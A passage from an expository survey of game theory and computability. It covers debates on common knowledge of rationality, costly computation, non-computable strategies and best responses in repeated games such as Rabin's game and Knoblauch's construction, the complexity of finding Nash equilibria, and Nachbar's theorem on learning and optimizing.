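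Binmore's standard also treats the opponent's action as fixed, which matters if players choose programs. In the donation game, "always defect" is optimal by that standard. But Rubinstein describes a program that recognizes its own text and cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two players who use it get 2 each, and either would get 0 by switching to "always defect", so a player facing this program does better by submitting a copy of it.

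These replies are less effective against the eductive account of equilibrium, because they don't explain how players would find strategies that fit together by reasoning alone. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, examined the usual assumption that rationality is common knowledge: each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. In Matching Pennies, this assumption permits every action, because an endless chain of beliefs like the one between Holmes and Moriarty can justify any of them.

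Each step in this chain is consistent with the others, but Sugden argued that they give a player no reason to start with one belief rather than another. He attributed essentially the same argument to Binmore. The argument doesn't depend on the limits of computers, because even a player who could calculate anything would have no reason to choose a particular starting belief.

One objection is that all subjective beliefs are ungrounded to some extent. Sugden replied that a meteorologist who forecasts rain in Norwich ten days ahead can at least explain her forecast using climate records, current conditions and a theory of the weather. Common knowledge of perfect rationality is a theoretical assumption, and nobody has records of games played under it. A player's beliefs would therefore have to follow from the theory's premises, which are not sufficient to derive them.

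John Harsanyi and the philosopher Brian Skyrms had described procedures in which players start from commonly known probabilities and revise them until they reach an equilibrium. In Sugden's view, neither had shown that a rational player must follow such a procedure or explained where the starting probabilities come from. He concluded that common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption in games like Matching Pennies.

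Sugden raised a related problem about the Centipede game, which Binmore had also discussed. In Sugden's version, player A can stop at once, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 so that player B receives £10. B can then stop or pay £1 so that A receives £10. If B pays, A makes the last choice, whether to pay £1 so that B receives another £10.

At her last move she would stop, because £9 is better than £8. He would expect this and stop at his move, getting £10 instead of £9. So she should stop at once instead of losing £1. But showing that stopping is best requires predicting what he would do if she paid. Common knowledge of rationality implies that she won't pay, so it doesn't determine what he would think if she did. He might decide that she was irrational and would pay again at the end, in which case he should pay too.

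Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, defend the assumption of rationality by tracing this and several other paradoxes to a single mistake. A theorist assumes something about how the players behave, and then keeps assuming it while a player considers behaving differently. In the Centipede game, theorists who argue for stopping assume that the second player would remain certain that the first player is rational, even after the first player made a move that this rationality had ruled out. Dekel and Gul find the same mistake in the argument that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate because two identical reasoners will act alike. They accept that both players will act alike, but only because both will defect. If one player cooperated instead, she could not assume that the other would too.

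Applied to Binmore's model, Dekel and Gul's point is that players may predict each other correctly in equilibrium without being able to predict every opponent. This answers the claim that equilibrium requires a universal predictor, but not Sugden's question about where the players' beliefs come from. Dekel and Gul are themselves dissatisfied with existing attempts to derive Nash equilibrium from assumptions about what players know, and they acknowledge that game theorists disagree about how to resolve the Centipede paradox.

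### Machines as players, and computation at a price

Binmore concluded that game theorists should model how players think. He later called the foundations of game theory "a mess" in a paper that Eddie Dekel responded to in his *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*. Binmore proposed treating players explicitly as computing machines, studying how they reach equilibrium, and classifying definitions of equilibrium by the environments in which they make sense. A machine model would also show what players would do if they were slightly different, the kind of information the Centipede argument lacks.

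Dekel agreed that definitions of equilibrium should match the environment, but he doubted that machines provide a firmer basis than other assumptions about how people decide. A theorist still has to choose the machines and the adjustment process, and the results can depend on details such as whether time is continuous or how often random mutations occur. He also thought that conventional theory could account for much of the existing work on simple machines by assuming that players prefer simple strategies.

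Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of bounded rationality, drew a more radical lesson. In a 1996 letter that Rubinstein quotes, he recalled concluding from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book that rationality became "irremediably ill-defined" once players could outguess each other. He wanted economists to find out by observation how people actually reason.

Binmore's critique would apply even to players with unlimited time and memory. Limiting these resources can change which outcomes are equilibria. In 1985 Abraham Neyman studied a donation-type game with a known last round, in which players without such limits defect throughout. His players had to use finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number grows no faster than some power of the number of rounds, and the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium close to full cooperation. The players use their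 early moves to exchange messages, and remembering the messages uses up states they would need to count to the last round. Rubinstein doubted that this explains human cooperation, because he expected people to cooperate even in short games with plenty of time to think.

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) proposed a general framework in which each player chooses a Turing machine, and her payoff depends on how much computation the machines do as well as on their actions. Halpern and Pass (2019) review this approach in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*. The payoff can take into account running time, memory, program size, or the effort of switching from a familiar program to a new one. They give the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who thinks for longer is more likely to be right but may be too late to press the buzzer.

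Endless simulation is a bad strategy if running time reduces a player's payoff. Winning a round of Matching Pennies instead of losing it raises the payoff by 2. If each step of computation subtracts 0.001, a program that simulates its opponent for more than 2,000 steps loses more than it could gain. The best program also depends on what opponents are likely to do, so a player may be better off with a fast program that is sometimes wrong than with a slower, more accurate one.

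But penalizing computation can also remove an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, minus a small penalty ε if she randomizes. Whatever strategy her opponent uses, at least one single move scores as well on average as any mix of moves, and always playing that move avoids the penalty. Neither player would therefore randomize in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them could do better by switching to another move, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass report that an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if randomizing carries no penalty and all the relevant probabilities are computable.

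## Games with computable rules and non-computable strategies

The contrarian defeats a predictor by running its code. A program can also fail at a game in which nobody reads any code, when a winning strategy exists but no program can carry it out. The first example of such a game had only three moves.

### Rabin's game

In 1957, the logician Michael Rabin described a game with no chance moves and no hidden information. It uses a computable function g from whole numbers to whole numbers.

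1. Player I names a number i.
2. Player II, knowing i, names a number j.
3. Player I, knowing both, names a number k.

Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise player II wins. Anyone can check the result by computing g(k).

Let G be the set of all values that g takes. Player II wants the sum i + j to be outside G, because then no choice of k can win for player I. Rabin's proof requires G to be a simple set. A set is simple if a program can list its members and infinitely many numbers are outside it, but no program can list an infinite set of numbers that are all outside it.

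The logician Emil Post had shown in 1944 how to build such a set. His construction numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and runs them side by side. The first time program e prints a number greater than 2e, the construction adds that number to G. A program that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one greater than 2e, so its list includes a member of G. Many numbers still stay outside G, because only programs 0 to n − 1 can add a number that is 2n or less, so at least n + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2n are never added.

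Player II can always win, because for any i some number outside G is at least as large as i, and he can name the difference as j. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, explains why no program can do this for every i. Suppose a program could compute a winning reply f(i) to each i. Every sum i + f(i) would then be outside G, and a program could list these sums. The list would contain infinitely many different numbers, because each sum is at least as large as its i. But G is a simple set, so no program can list infinitely many numbers outside it. Player I has no winning strategy at all, so neither player has a computable one.

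Suppes called the theorem surprising because classical results of Zermelo and von Neumann guarantee that one of the players has a winning strategy. Those results don't provide a way to compute the moves. A program can find a winning k for any sum in G by computing g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on, but the search never ends if the sum is outside G. Player II therefore needs to know which searches will halt, and a halting oracle would let him play perfectly.

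Games that go on forever can require strategies that are much harder to compute. Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, showed that such a game, if its rules are computable, always has a winning strategy in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, but no single level of the hierarchy is enough for all of these games. The hierarchy is built by repeatedly adding halting oracles for machines that already have weaker ones.

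Rabin also showed that if the players repeat the three-move game and player II always uses the same computable strategy, player I can learn how to beat it after finitely many games. She can name a new i each time, record his reply, and keep searching for a k that matches any of the sums so far. His strategy must fail for some i, so her search eventually succeeds, and she can repeat the winning moves from then on.

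A program with access to random numbers can play some versions of Rabin's game very well, although no program can win every time. If Post's construction used 100e as the threshold instead of 2e, at most about 1 percent of the numbers up to any large bound would be in G. Player II could then win about 99 percent of the time, whatever i was, by picking the sum at random from a long enough range above i.

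### An opponent who asks undecidable questions

In the repeated donation game, each player has only two actions per round, but a strategy has to cover infinitely many rounds. A computable strategy is one for which a program takes the history of play and returns the next action. Suppose each player wants the highest long-run average payoff per round. (If the average never settles down, the relevant figure is its limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning.)

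Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that some computable strategies in this kind of game have best responses, none of which are computable. The version below adapts a construction from Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*.

A program run on its own text may halt and print 0, halt and print something else, or never halt. Suppose a program S always halts and, given the text of any program, prints 1 if that program prints 0 when run on its own text, and prints 0 if it prints something else. If the program never halts, S may print either 0 or 1. When S is run on its own text, it should have printed 1 if it prints 0, and 0 if it prints 1. So no such program exists.

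An opponent can make a player's payoff depend on this sorting problem. He uses rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests, where round 2ⁿ tests whether the player can tell what program n prints. The player cooperates to answer "it prints 0" and defects to answer "it prints something else". The opponent runs all the programs in the background, adding programs and steps as the game goes on. Once program n has halted, he checks the player's move in round 2ⁿ. He cooperates until he finds a wrong answer, then defects forever. If program n never halts, he punishes neither answer.

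This strategy is computable, because the opponent does only a finite amount of simulation before each move. The best response is to answer every test correctly and defect in all other rounds. It earns 3 in nearly every round, and the tests are too rare to change the long-run average (only nine in the first thousand rounds).

No program can carry out this response. If a program got every test right, someone could simulate its play against the opponent and use its action in round 2ⁿ to sort program n. Every program must therefore get some test wrong. The opponent eventually discovers the mistake, and from then on the program earns at most 0 per round, so its long-run average is at most 0, compared with 3 for the best response.

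The opponent himself loses 1 in nearly every round against the best response. Dargaj and Simonsen note that Knoblauch's strategy was not known to be part of an equilibrium, and they show how to build a strategy that is. In the donation game, both players can cooperate outside the tests and defect forever if the other fails to do so. The opponent also punishes wrong answers. Each player then averages 2 and can't gain by changing strategy. Only the opponent's strategy in this equilibrium is computable.

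They also replace permanent punishment with temporary punishment, so that both strategies remain best responses after any history of play. An opponent who discovers a wrong answer in round T defects until round T², by which time the punishment rounds account for most of the player's average payoff. Finitely many mistakes no longer affect the player's long-run payoff. But a program that made only finitely many mistakes could be corrected with a finite table of answers, and the corrected program would solve the sorting problem. Every program therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, and repeated punishment keeps lowering its average payoff.

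Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, strengthened Knoblauch's result with an opponent whose program is fast. The opponent divides the game into phases, each about as long as all earlier phases combined. In each phase, he checks one program, one past test round and one running time. If the program would have taken exactly that long to produce the move the player made in the test round, he defects throughout the phase. Otherwise, he cooperates.

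A player who follows program i always matches its moves, so the opponent punishes her infinitely often by defecting. When each punishment ends, it has taken up about half of the game so far. In the donation game, her long-run average payoff is therefore at most 1.5. (Fortnow and Whang add 1 to all payoffs, so their figure is 2.5.) A player can average 3 if, whenever the opponent tests a program, she does the opposite of what that program would do. No program can follow this strategy, because it would have to do the opposite of its own move.

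### Which games are affected

The opponent's threat works because his action limits what the player can earn. In the donation game, her best payoff is 3 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. In Matching Pennies, she can earn 1 against any action she predicts. Dargaj and Simonsen call a game trivial for a player if her best payoff is the same against every action of the opponent.

In a trivial game, every computable strategy has a computable best response, which runs the opponent's program before each round and chooses the best action against the predicted move. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that in every other finite two-player game, some computable strategy has a best response but no computable best response. A program can check whether a game is trivial by reading its payoff table once.

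They also prove that every non-trivial game contains a computable strategy with no best response. In the donation game, one such strategy is to defect until the player first defects. If she does so in round t, the opponent then defects in every later round divisible by t + 1 and cooperates in the rest. By always defecting from round t onwards, she averages 3t/(t + 1), which is 1.5 if she starts in round 1, 2.7 in round 9, and 2.97 in round 99. Waiting one more round always raises her average, but waiting forever earns nothing, so even unlimited computing power would not give her a best response.

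The condition is stricter if the strategy must be part of an equilibrium. The player must have at least two actions, and some equilibrium of the repeated game must give her more than her minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold her to if she responds as well as possible. In the donation game, her minmax payoff is 0 and mutual cooperation gives her 2.

The table includes two other games that Dargaj and Simonsen discuss. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Deadlock resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

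| Repeated game | Does some computable strategy have a best response but no computable one? | Can such a strategy be part of an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | No | No |
| Donation game | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock | Yes | No |

The result for Matching Pennies is compatible with the contrarian proof, which rules out only a program that beats every opponent. A player can still do well against a large class of opponents without seeing their code. Fortnow and Whang describe a program that lists all strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of the number of rounds. The program plays to beat the first strategy on the list until it loses a round, then plays to beat the second, and so on. It eventually reaches the opponent's strategy and wins every round after that.

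This method doesn't extend to all computable strategies, because no program can list them all without including some programs that fail to halt. This limit matters for players who learn from experience. Nachbar (1996) studies such players in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*.

### Discounting makes good responses computable

No finite number of rounds affects a long-run average, so an opponent can wait as long as he likes before punishing a mistake. Discounting weakens this threat because distant payoffs count for little. This also makes it harder for an opponent to set tests in the donation game, because cooperating in a test lowers the player's payoff by 1 immediately, while the punishment for wrongly defecting may come so late that it barely matters to her.

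In 1996, Nachbar and Zame nevertheless proved a version of the result for discounted payoffs in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, this version covers a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, its proof uses the same sorting problem, and its strategies are part of an equilibrium. Nachbar and Zame's conditions on the game are sufficient, but they conjectured that these conditions are not necessary, and there was still no full characterization when Dargaj and Simonsen wrote.

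However, a player with discounted payoffs can always compute an ε-best response to a computable opponent if she has his program. She chooses a horizon of T rounds, simulates his replies to every possible T-round sequence of her moves, and plays the sequence that earns the most. After round T she can do anything.

This truncation works because the remaining rounds can't change her payoff by much. Multiply discounted totals by 1 − δ, so that earning 2 in every round has a value of 2. The rounds after T then have a total weight of δᵀ. Payoffs in the donation game range from −1 to 3, so playing badly after round T can cost her at most 4δᵀ. For δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, she needs 4 × 0.9ᵀ ≤ 0.01, which first holds at T = 57. (If ε applies to the discounted total itself, without the factor 1 − δ, she needs 79 rounds.)

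| Discount factor δ | Rounds needed for ε = 0.01 | Sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 57 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.99 | 597 | about 5 × 10¹⁷⁹ |

The number of sequences doubles with each round, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. At a billion sequences a second, the case δ = 0.9 would take about four and a half years. A cleverer method may be much faster against a particular opponent, but the argument shows only that some program finishes.

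When a player simulates an opponent who sets tests, she learns which mistakes he would punish within the horizon. She may still fail other tests, but those punishments come too late to lower her payoff by more than ε. An exact best response has no such cutoff, so it can depend on infinitely many tests.

Truncation also requires the opponent's program to halt after every history, and it may not halt if it tries to run the player's program. The method doesn't work when payoffs are long-run averages, where Fortnow and Whang found that programs can fall short of the best response by a fixed amount. They obtained a similar result for discounted games when one strategy has to remain nearly optimal as δ approaches 1. The player can choose a long enough horizon for each fixed δ, but no finite horizon is long enough for every δ below 1.

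### Can a program find an equilibrium?

In a game played once by two players, a program can always find a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions. It can go through the sets of actions that each player might mix and solve a system of linear equations and inequalities for the probabilities.

A real number is computable if a program can calculate it to any number of decimal places. *Computability and Robustness of Equilibrium in Finite Games* (Prasad, 1999) showed that every finite game with computable real payoffs has an equilibrium in which the players use computable probabilities. But no algorithm can find an equilibrium for every such game. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) derives this from a sequence of games that a program can list, although no program can list equilibria for them.

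*How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly 2010) shows that the problem already arises when one player chooses between two actions. The sorting problem provides an example. Suppose a program P is run on its own text. If P halts after s steps and prints 0, action a has payoff −2⁻ˢ and action b has payoff 0. If it halts after s steps and prints something else, the two payoffs are swapped. If P never halts, both payoffs are 0.

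Both payoffs are computable, because running P for n steps determines them to within 2⁻ⁿ. The better action is b if P prints 0, a if it prints something else, and either one if P never halts. A program that always chose a best action would therefore solve the sorting problem, which is impossible. Yet for each individual P, at least one of the one-line programs "choose a" and "choose b" is correct. The problem is also easy if small errors are allowed, since a program that runs P for ten steps and picks the action that then looks better will lose less than 0.001.

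Mixed strategies make exact equilibria harder to find. In one version of Matching Pennies, the first player gets *a* if both play heads, *b* − *a* if both play tails, and 0 if they differ, while the second player loses whatever the first gets. If *a* and *b* − *a* are both positive, then in equilibrium the second player plays tails with a probability *q* that makes the first player indifferent between heads and tails, so *a*(1 − *q*) = (*b* − *a*)*q*, which gives *q* = *a*/*b*. If *a* and *b* are both very small, even a very accurate approximation of them may give no information about their ratio. If both are 0, any *q* will do, but a program working from approximations can never confirm that they are 0.

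Pauly uses the term robust division for the task of returning a/b if b is positive, or any number between 0 and 1 if a and b are both 0. Finding Nash equilibria of two-player games is exactly as hard as carrying out a finite number of these divisions, even when the games are zero-sum. A device that could test whether a real number is 0 would make it possible to find equilibria, as would a reflective oracle.

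Prasad points out that approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, are always computable with existing algorithms. The practical difficulty is how long the calculation takes.

### Non-computable and slow

No program can play a non-computable strategy, however fast the computer it runs on. A strategy that is computable but slow may become practical with a better algorithm, a faster machine or more information about the opponent.

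Nachbar and Zame note that every finite automaton has a best response that another automaton can carry out. Finding that response may require a Turing machine, but a Turing machine can always do it, though the computation may be slow. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) studies a player who is unsure which automaton she faces. Finding her best response can take more than polynomial time, but it takes only polynomial time if she knows in advance how many automata the opponent might be using.

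A player may also need a long time to learn how an opponent behaves. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock, defecting until the player makes a particular sequence of moves. An automaton with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves. There are 2²⁰ such sequences, so whatever method the player uses, some such automaton will defect throughout the first million rounds. She can eventually find the combination by trying them all. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, a player can learn to beat any deterministic automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in its size, because she learns something from each round she loses and the automaton cannot punish her for experimenting.

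Even when an equilibrium can be computed, finding it can be slow. Pauly reports that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with whole-number or fractional payoffs is PPAD-complete, which places it among the hardest of a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Asking for an equilibrium with particular features can be harder still. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-hard. A fast general method for this problem would therefore yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

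Such results can depend on how the theorist models the players. Earlier work had suggested that even approximate equilibria of repeated games were intractable to compute. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) found that this conclusion changes with a slight change to the model, which limits the players themselves to polynomial time. This limit restricts how a player can deviate from an equilibrium as well as how she can look for one.

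## Nachbar's theorem on predicting and optimizing together

Players who can't find an equilibrium by reasoning might still learn one by playing the same opponent for long enough. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees this if the players' starting beliefs satisfy a certain condition. Nachbar asked whether open-minded players would satisfy it, or whether the condition already requires the coordination that learning was supposed to produce.

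### Learning from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's players discount future payoffs. Each player starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the other player's possible strategies for the whole repeated game, and chooses a best response to it. A player's belief contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player actually uses.

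Suppose a player in Matching Pennies thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her opponent always plays heads and a 99 percent chance that her opponent flips a fair coin. If the opponent does always play heads, she gives that strategy a probability of 91 percent after ten rounds and more than 99.99 percent after 20.

A grain of truth is enough even if she considers many other strategies. Suppose her opponent's strategy is deterministic and she gives it an initial probability of 1 percent. Her initial belief then gives at least 1 percent to the sequence of moves he has played so far, because his real strategy alone contributes that much. The probability of that sequence is the product of the probabilities she gave to his actual moves, one round at a time. If she gave his move 90 percent or less in 44 rounds, the product would be at most 0.9⁴⁴, which is below 1 percent. So she can give his move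 90 percent or less in at most 43 rounds, however long the game lasts.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also covers opponents who randomize and forecasts that look several rounds ahead. For any number of rounds and any margin of error, the player's probabilities for all sequences of play of that length eventually stay within that margin of the true probabilities. Both players then choose best responses to nearly correct forecasts, so their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

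Each player may remain wrong about how the other would react to moves that neither makes. As Nachbar explains, Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by constructing an equilibrium with approximately the same path of play, in which each player would react to those moves as the other expects. They also prove the theorem under absolute continuity, a weaker condition than a grain of truth. It requires each player to give positive probability to every set of infinite histories that has positive probability under the strategies the players actually use.

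No belief allows a player to predict every possible opponent. Whatever forecasting rule she uses, an opponent who never plays the side she thinks more likely will make her forecast wrong by at least one half in every round. She has to leave some strategies out, and the difficulty is choosing which. If each player starts certain that the other will play their part of a particular equilibrium, both predict correctly from the first round, but only because the theorist has assumed the equilibrium. Nachbar wanted to know whether players who consider a wide range of strategies would reach an equilibrium by learning.

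### Three strategies for Matching Pennies

Nachbar's main example is repeated Matching Pennies between players who each consider three strategies: tossing a fair coin in every round, always playing heads, and always playing tails. Each player gives all three positive probability and learns to predict an opponent who uses any of them.

However, none of the three strategies is a best response to such a belief. Suppose the first player, who wins if the choices match, gives probability 0.5 to the coin, 0.3 to "always heads" and 0.2 to "always tails". The table gives her expected payoff per round from round 2 onwards.

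| Her strategy | Against the coin | Against "always heads" | Against "always tails" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always heads | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Always tails | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Copy his first move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first player's best plan is to open with heads, which she thinks the second player will play with probability 0.55, and then to copy his first move forever. The second player wins if the choices differ, so his best plan is to play the opposite of her first move from round 2 onwards. Neither plan is among the three strategies that the players consider possible.

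Suppose the second player has the same belief about her. He thinks heads is more likely, so he opens with tails, while she opens with heads. From round 2 on, she plays tails because he opened with tails, and he plays tails because she opened with heads. Their choices match, so she wins every round after the first.

She predicts him correctly, although she gave his real strategy zero probability. He would have switched to heads if she had opened with tails, but so far he has played only tails, just as "always tails" would. He has seen her play heads once and then tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so he is certain that she is tossing a coin. He therefore gives tails a probability of one half in every round, sees no reason to change his own move, and loses every round from then on.

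The other possible openings end similarly. One player wins every round, and the other wrongly believes that an opponent who always makes the same move is tossing a coin. In the game's only equilibrium, both players toss fair coins, and each of the four combinations of moves comes up in about a quarter of the rounds.

Nachbar also considers a version in which both players win if the choices match. If they open with different sides, each then copies the other's first move. They swap sides and fail to match in every later round, and each concludes that the other is tossing a coin. So the failure doesn't depend on the conflict of interest in Matching Pennies, or on its lack of an equilibrium in pure strategies.

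To follow the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players would have to toss coins from the start. But tossing a coin is a best response only for a player who gives no probability to her opponent using either constant strategy. If the player who wins by matching gives even a little probability to "always heads" and the rest to the coin, she does better by always playing heads. The players would therefore need equilibrium beliefs before the first round.

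### Neutrality

Nachbar proved that letting players consider more than three strategies doesn't resolve the conflict as long as the enlarged set is neutral. He calls the strategies in the set conventional. His players can calculate without limit and may use any strategy, but they choose a conventional one if it is as good as the alternatives. He defines two properties that a theory of learning would need.

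- **Conventional Prediction:** whenever both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict the course of play.
- **Conventional Optimization:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to her belief.

If both properties hold, both players choose conventional strategies and learn to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that play approaches an equilibrium. In the three-strategy example, the first property holds but the second fails.

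Both hold trivially if the only conventional strategies are the two that form an equilibrium. Neutrality, which has five conditions, excludes sets that a theorist has tailored this way.

1. The conventional set doesn't depend on the payoffs.
2. The same criteria apply to both players, and renaming the actions makes no difference.
3. If a strategy is conventional, so is any strategy that differs only by a fixed substitution of actions, such as playing tails wherever the original plays heads.
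4. Giving a player more actions doesn't shrink her conventional set.
5. If a strategy that randomizes is conventional, so is at least one pure strategy that it might happen to follow.

Nachbar defends the third condition by imagining a player whose forecasts keep failing because her opponent uses a trivial variant of a strategy she could learn to predict. A cautious player would have allowed for the variant. He defends the fifth condition by arguing that a randomizing strategy is more complicated than some of the pure strategies it might follow.

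Most sets defined by a limit on complexity are neutral. Examples include the set of all strategies that ignore the history of play, the set of all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, and the set of all strategies that a program can carry out. In the Battle of the Sexes, a set containing only "always *a*" is not neutral, because the third condition requires it to contain "always *b*" too. In Matching Pennies, a set containing only the fair coin violates the fifth condition.

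### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is a best response whatever the opponent does. It states that for any neutral set of conventional strategies, no beliefs give both players Conventional Prediction and Conventional Optimization, provided that one of the following holds:

- the players are impatient enough, with a discount factor δ close to 0; or
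- the game satisfies what Nachbar calls Assumption M, in which case δ can be anything below 1.

Assumption M pairs each of a player's actions with the opponent's action against which she would gain the most by switching, and requires her payoff in every such pair to be below her minmax payoff. In Matching Pennies, she gets −1 in these pairs, and her minmax payoff is 0. In the Battle of the Sexes, she gets 0, and her minmax payoff is 2/3, which the opponent enforces by playing *a* with probability 1/3.

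The theorem doesn't apply to the donation game, where defecting is dominant. If δ is below one quarter, "always defect" is a best response to any belief, because no future reward could make up for the immediate loss from cooperating. "Always defect" is also conventional in any neutral set, because under the third condition, replacing every action in a conventional strategy with defection gives another conventional strategy.

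For Matching Pennies, the proof has four steps.

1. Let s be any pure conventional strategy for the first player. Define a counter-strategy s′ for the second player, which plays the opposite of what s would play after each history. When s meets s′, the first player loses every round.
2. The counter-strategy is conventional. By the second condition of neutrality, s is conventional for the second player too. By the third, so is the version with heads and tails swapped, which is s′.
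3. Suppose Conventional Prediction holds. If s meets s′, the first player eventually becomes almost certain that she will lose each of the next many rounds by continuing with s. She could expect 0 per round by tossing coins instead.
4. A best response to her initial belief would still be a best response to her revised belief after any history she had thought possible. Continuing with s is not, so s was never a best response.

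In step 3, later rounds can't make up for her losses if she foresees enough of them. Suppose δ is 0.9 and she is certain to lose the next seven rounds. If payoffs are multiplied by 1 − δ, as before, those rounds have a total weight of 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. Even if she expects to win every round after that, her expected payoff is about −0.04, so tossing coins is better. If δ is 0.99, she has to foresee 69 losses in a row for tossing coins to be better. Learning to predict eventually gives her accurate forecasts over any finite number of rounds, so the argument works for every δ below 1.

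Without Assumption M, a patient player could correctly foresee low payoffs and still continue with s, believing, perhaps wrongly, that doing so will lead to higher payoffs later. An impatient player doesn't care about later payoffs, so she switches as soon as she can predict the next move.

The proof also covers conventional strategies that randomize. If a mixture is a best response, so is every pure strategy it might follow, because otherwise the player could gain by dropping the worse ones. The fifth condition makes at least one of these pure strategies conventional. But no pure conventional strategy is a best response, so the mixture isn't one either.

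The counter-strategy resembles the contrarian, but the second player doesn't need to read the first player's program, and he may never use s′. The conflict arises because the first player's belief allows her to learn s′. Nachbar compares the search for a conventional best response with Binmore's search for a procedure that is optimal against every opponent. He also compares departures from neutrality with Canning's restricted domains, which had to fix in advance which equilibrium would be played.

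He also applies the argument to the plausible principle that a rational player should regard whatever is optimal for her as possible for her opponent. In one version of the game Chicken, both players get 0 if both choose X, and 1 if both choose Y. If their choices differ, the one who chose X gets 10 and the other gets 9. A player always does better by choosing differently from her opponent, so the counter-strategy to s is s itself. If a player could learn to predict an opponent who used her own strategy, that strategy would not be a best response. The principle therefore fails if regarding a strategy as possible means being able to learn to predict it. Nachbar concludes that optimizing players must be somewhat naive about each other.

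### What the theorem leaves possible

According to the theorem, open-minded beliefs don't guarantee successful prediction. It does not show that prediction usually fails. Two players who happen to start with correct equilibrium beliefs will predict each other perfectly, and in the three-strategy example, the first player predicted her opponent even though he used a strategy she had ruled out. Nachbar claims only that a theorist can't exclude failure. He doesn't estimate how often it occurs, because that would require assigning objective probabilities to what happens in the model, which he regards as another way of assuming coordination in advance.

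A failure of prediction may also do little damage. In fictitious play, a model from 1951, each player behaves as if the other were tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. She estimates the bias from the frequencies of his past moves and plays a best response to her estimate. Since both players choose their moves this way, neither is tossing such a coin, and both are wrong about each other. In Matching Pennies, the frequencies and the players' forecasts still approach the equilibrium probability of one half, although the moves usually follow a deterministic pattern that neither player notices. In some games with more actions or more players, the frequencies never converge, and play goes through cycles that would be obvious to an onlooker.

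Enlarging the conventional set doesn't help. If players consider strategies that remember the last ten rounds, their best responses use a longer memory. Adding strategies with that longer memory makes the best responses more complicated again. A set of every possible strategy includes all the best responses, but no player can learn to predict every strategy in it.

### Beliefs about every computable strategy

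A natural choice is to make every deterministic computable strategy conventional. Each has a finite program, so a theorist can number the strategies and give each a positive probability, for example by halving the probability at each step. The resulting belief contains a grain of truth about every opponent who uses a deterministic program. The set is neutral, because substituting one action for another takes only a few extra lines of code. So in the games the theorem covers, no deterministic computable strategy is a best response to this belief.

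Near-best responses are no easier to find. The relevant standard is a uniform ε-best response, which stays within ε of the best available payoff after every history the player thought possible. An ordinary ε-best response can do very badly in situations that seemed distant or unlikely at the start. In Matching Pennies, a player who continues with s against s′ eventually expects about −1 per round when she could get 0. So for any ε below 1, no deterministic program gives her a uniform ε-best response.

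This is compatible with the truncation argument, by which a player who looks far enough ahead can compute an ε-best response to a computable opponent. Nachbar notes that a similar method works if her belief is computable, meaning that a program can list the strategy programs she considers with their probabilities. After any history, another program can then approximate her revised belief and find a good plan for the next T rounds.

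A belief about all computable strategies isn't computable in this sense. Suppose a program could list strategy programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that always answer, with at least one for every computable strategy. Now define a new strategy that, in round n, plays the opposite of what pₙ would play after the same history. This strategy is computable, since a program can produce the nth entry and run it. But it differs from each pₙ in round n, so no program on the list carries it out, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. Listing all programs instead wouldn't work, because some of them never answer and no program can remove exactly those.

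Nachbar's players are not themselves programs, so they can hold beliefs limited to computable strategies and still optimize. They then use non-computable strategies, which those beliefs leave out. Nachbar similarly summarizes the general result as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. With reflective oracles, one can define a class of strategies to which this result does not apply.

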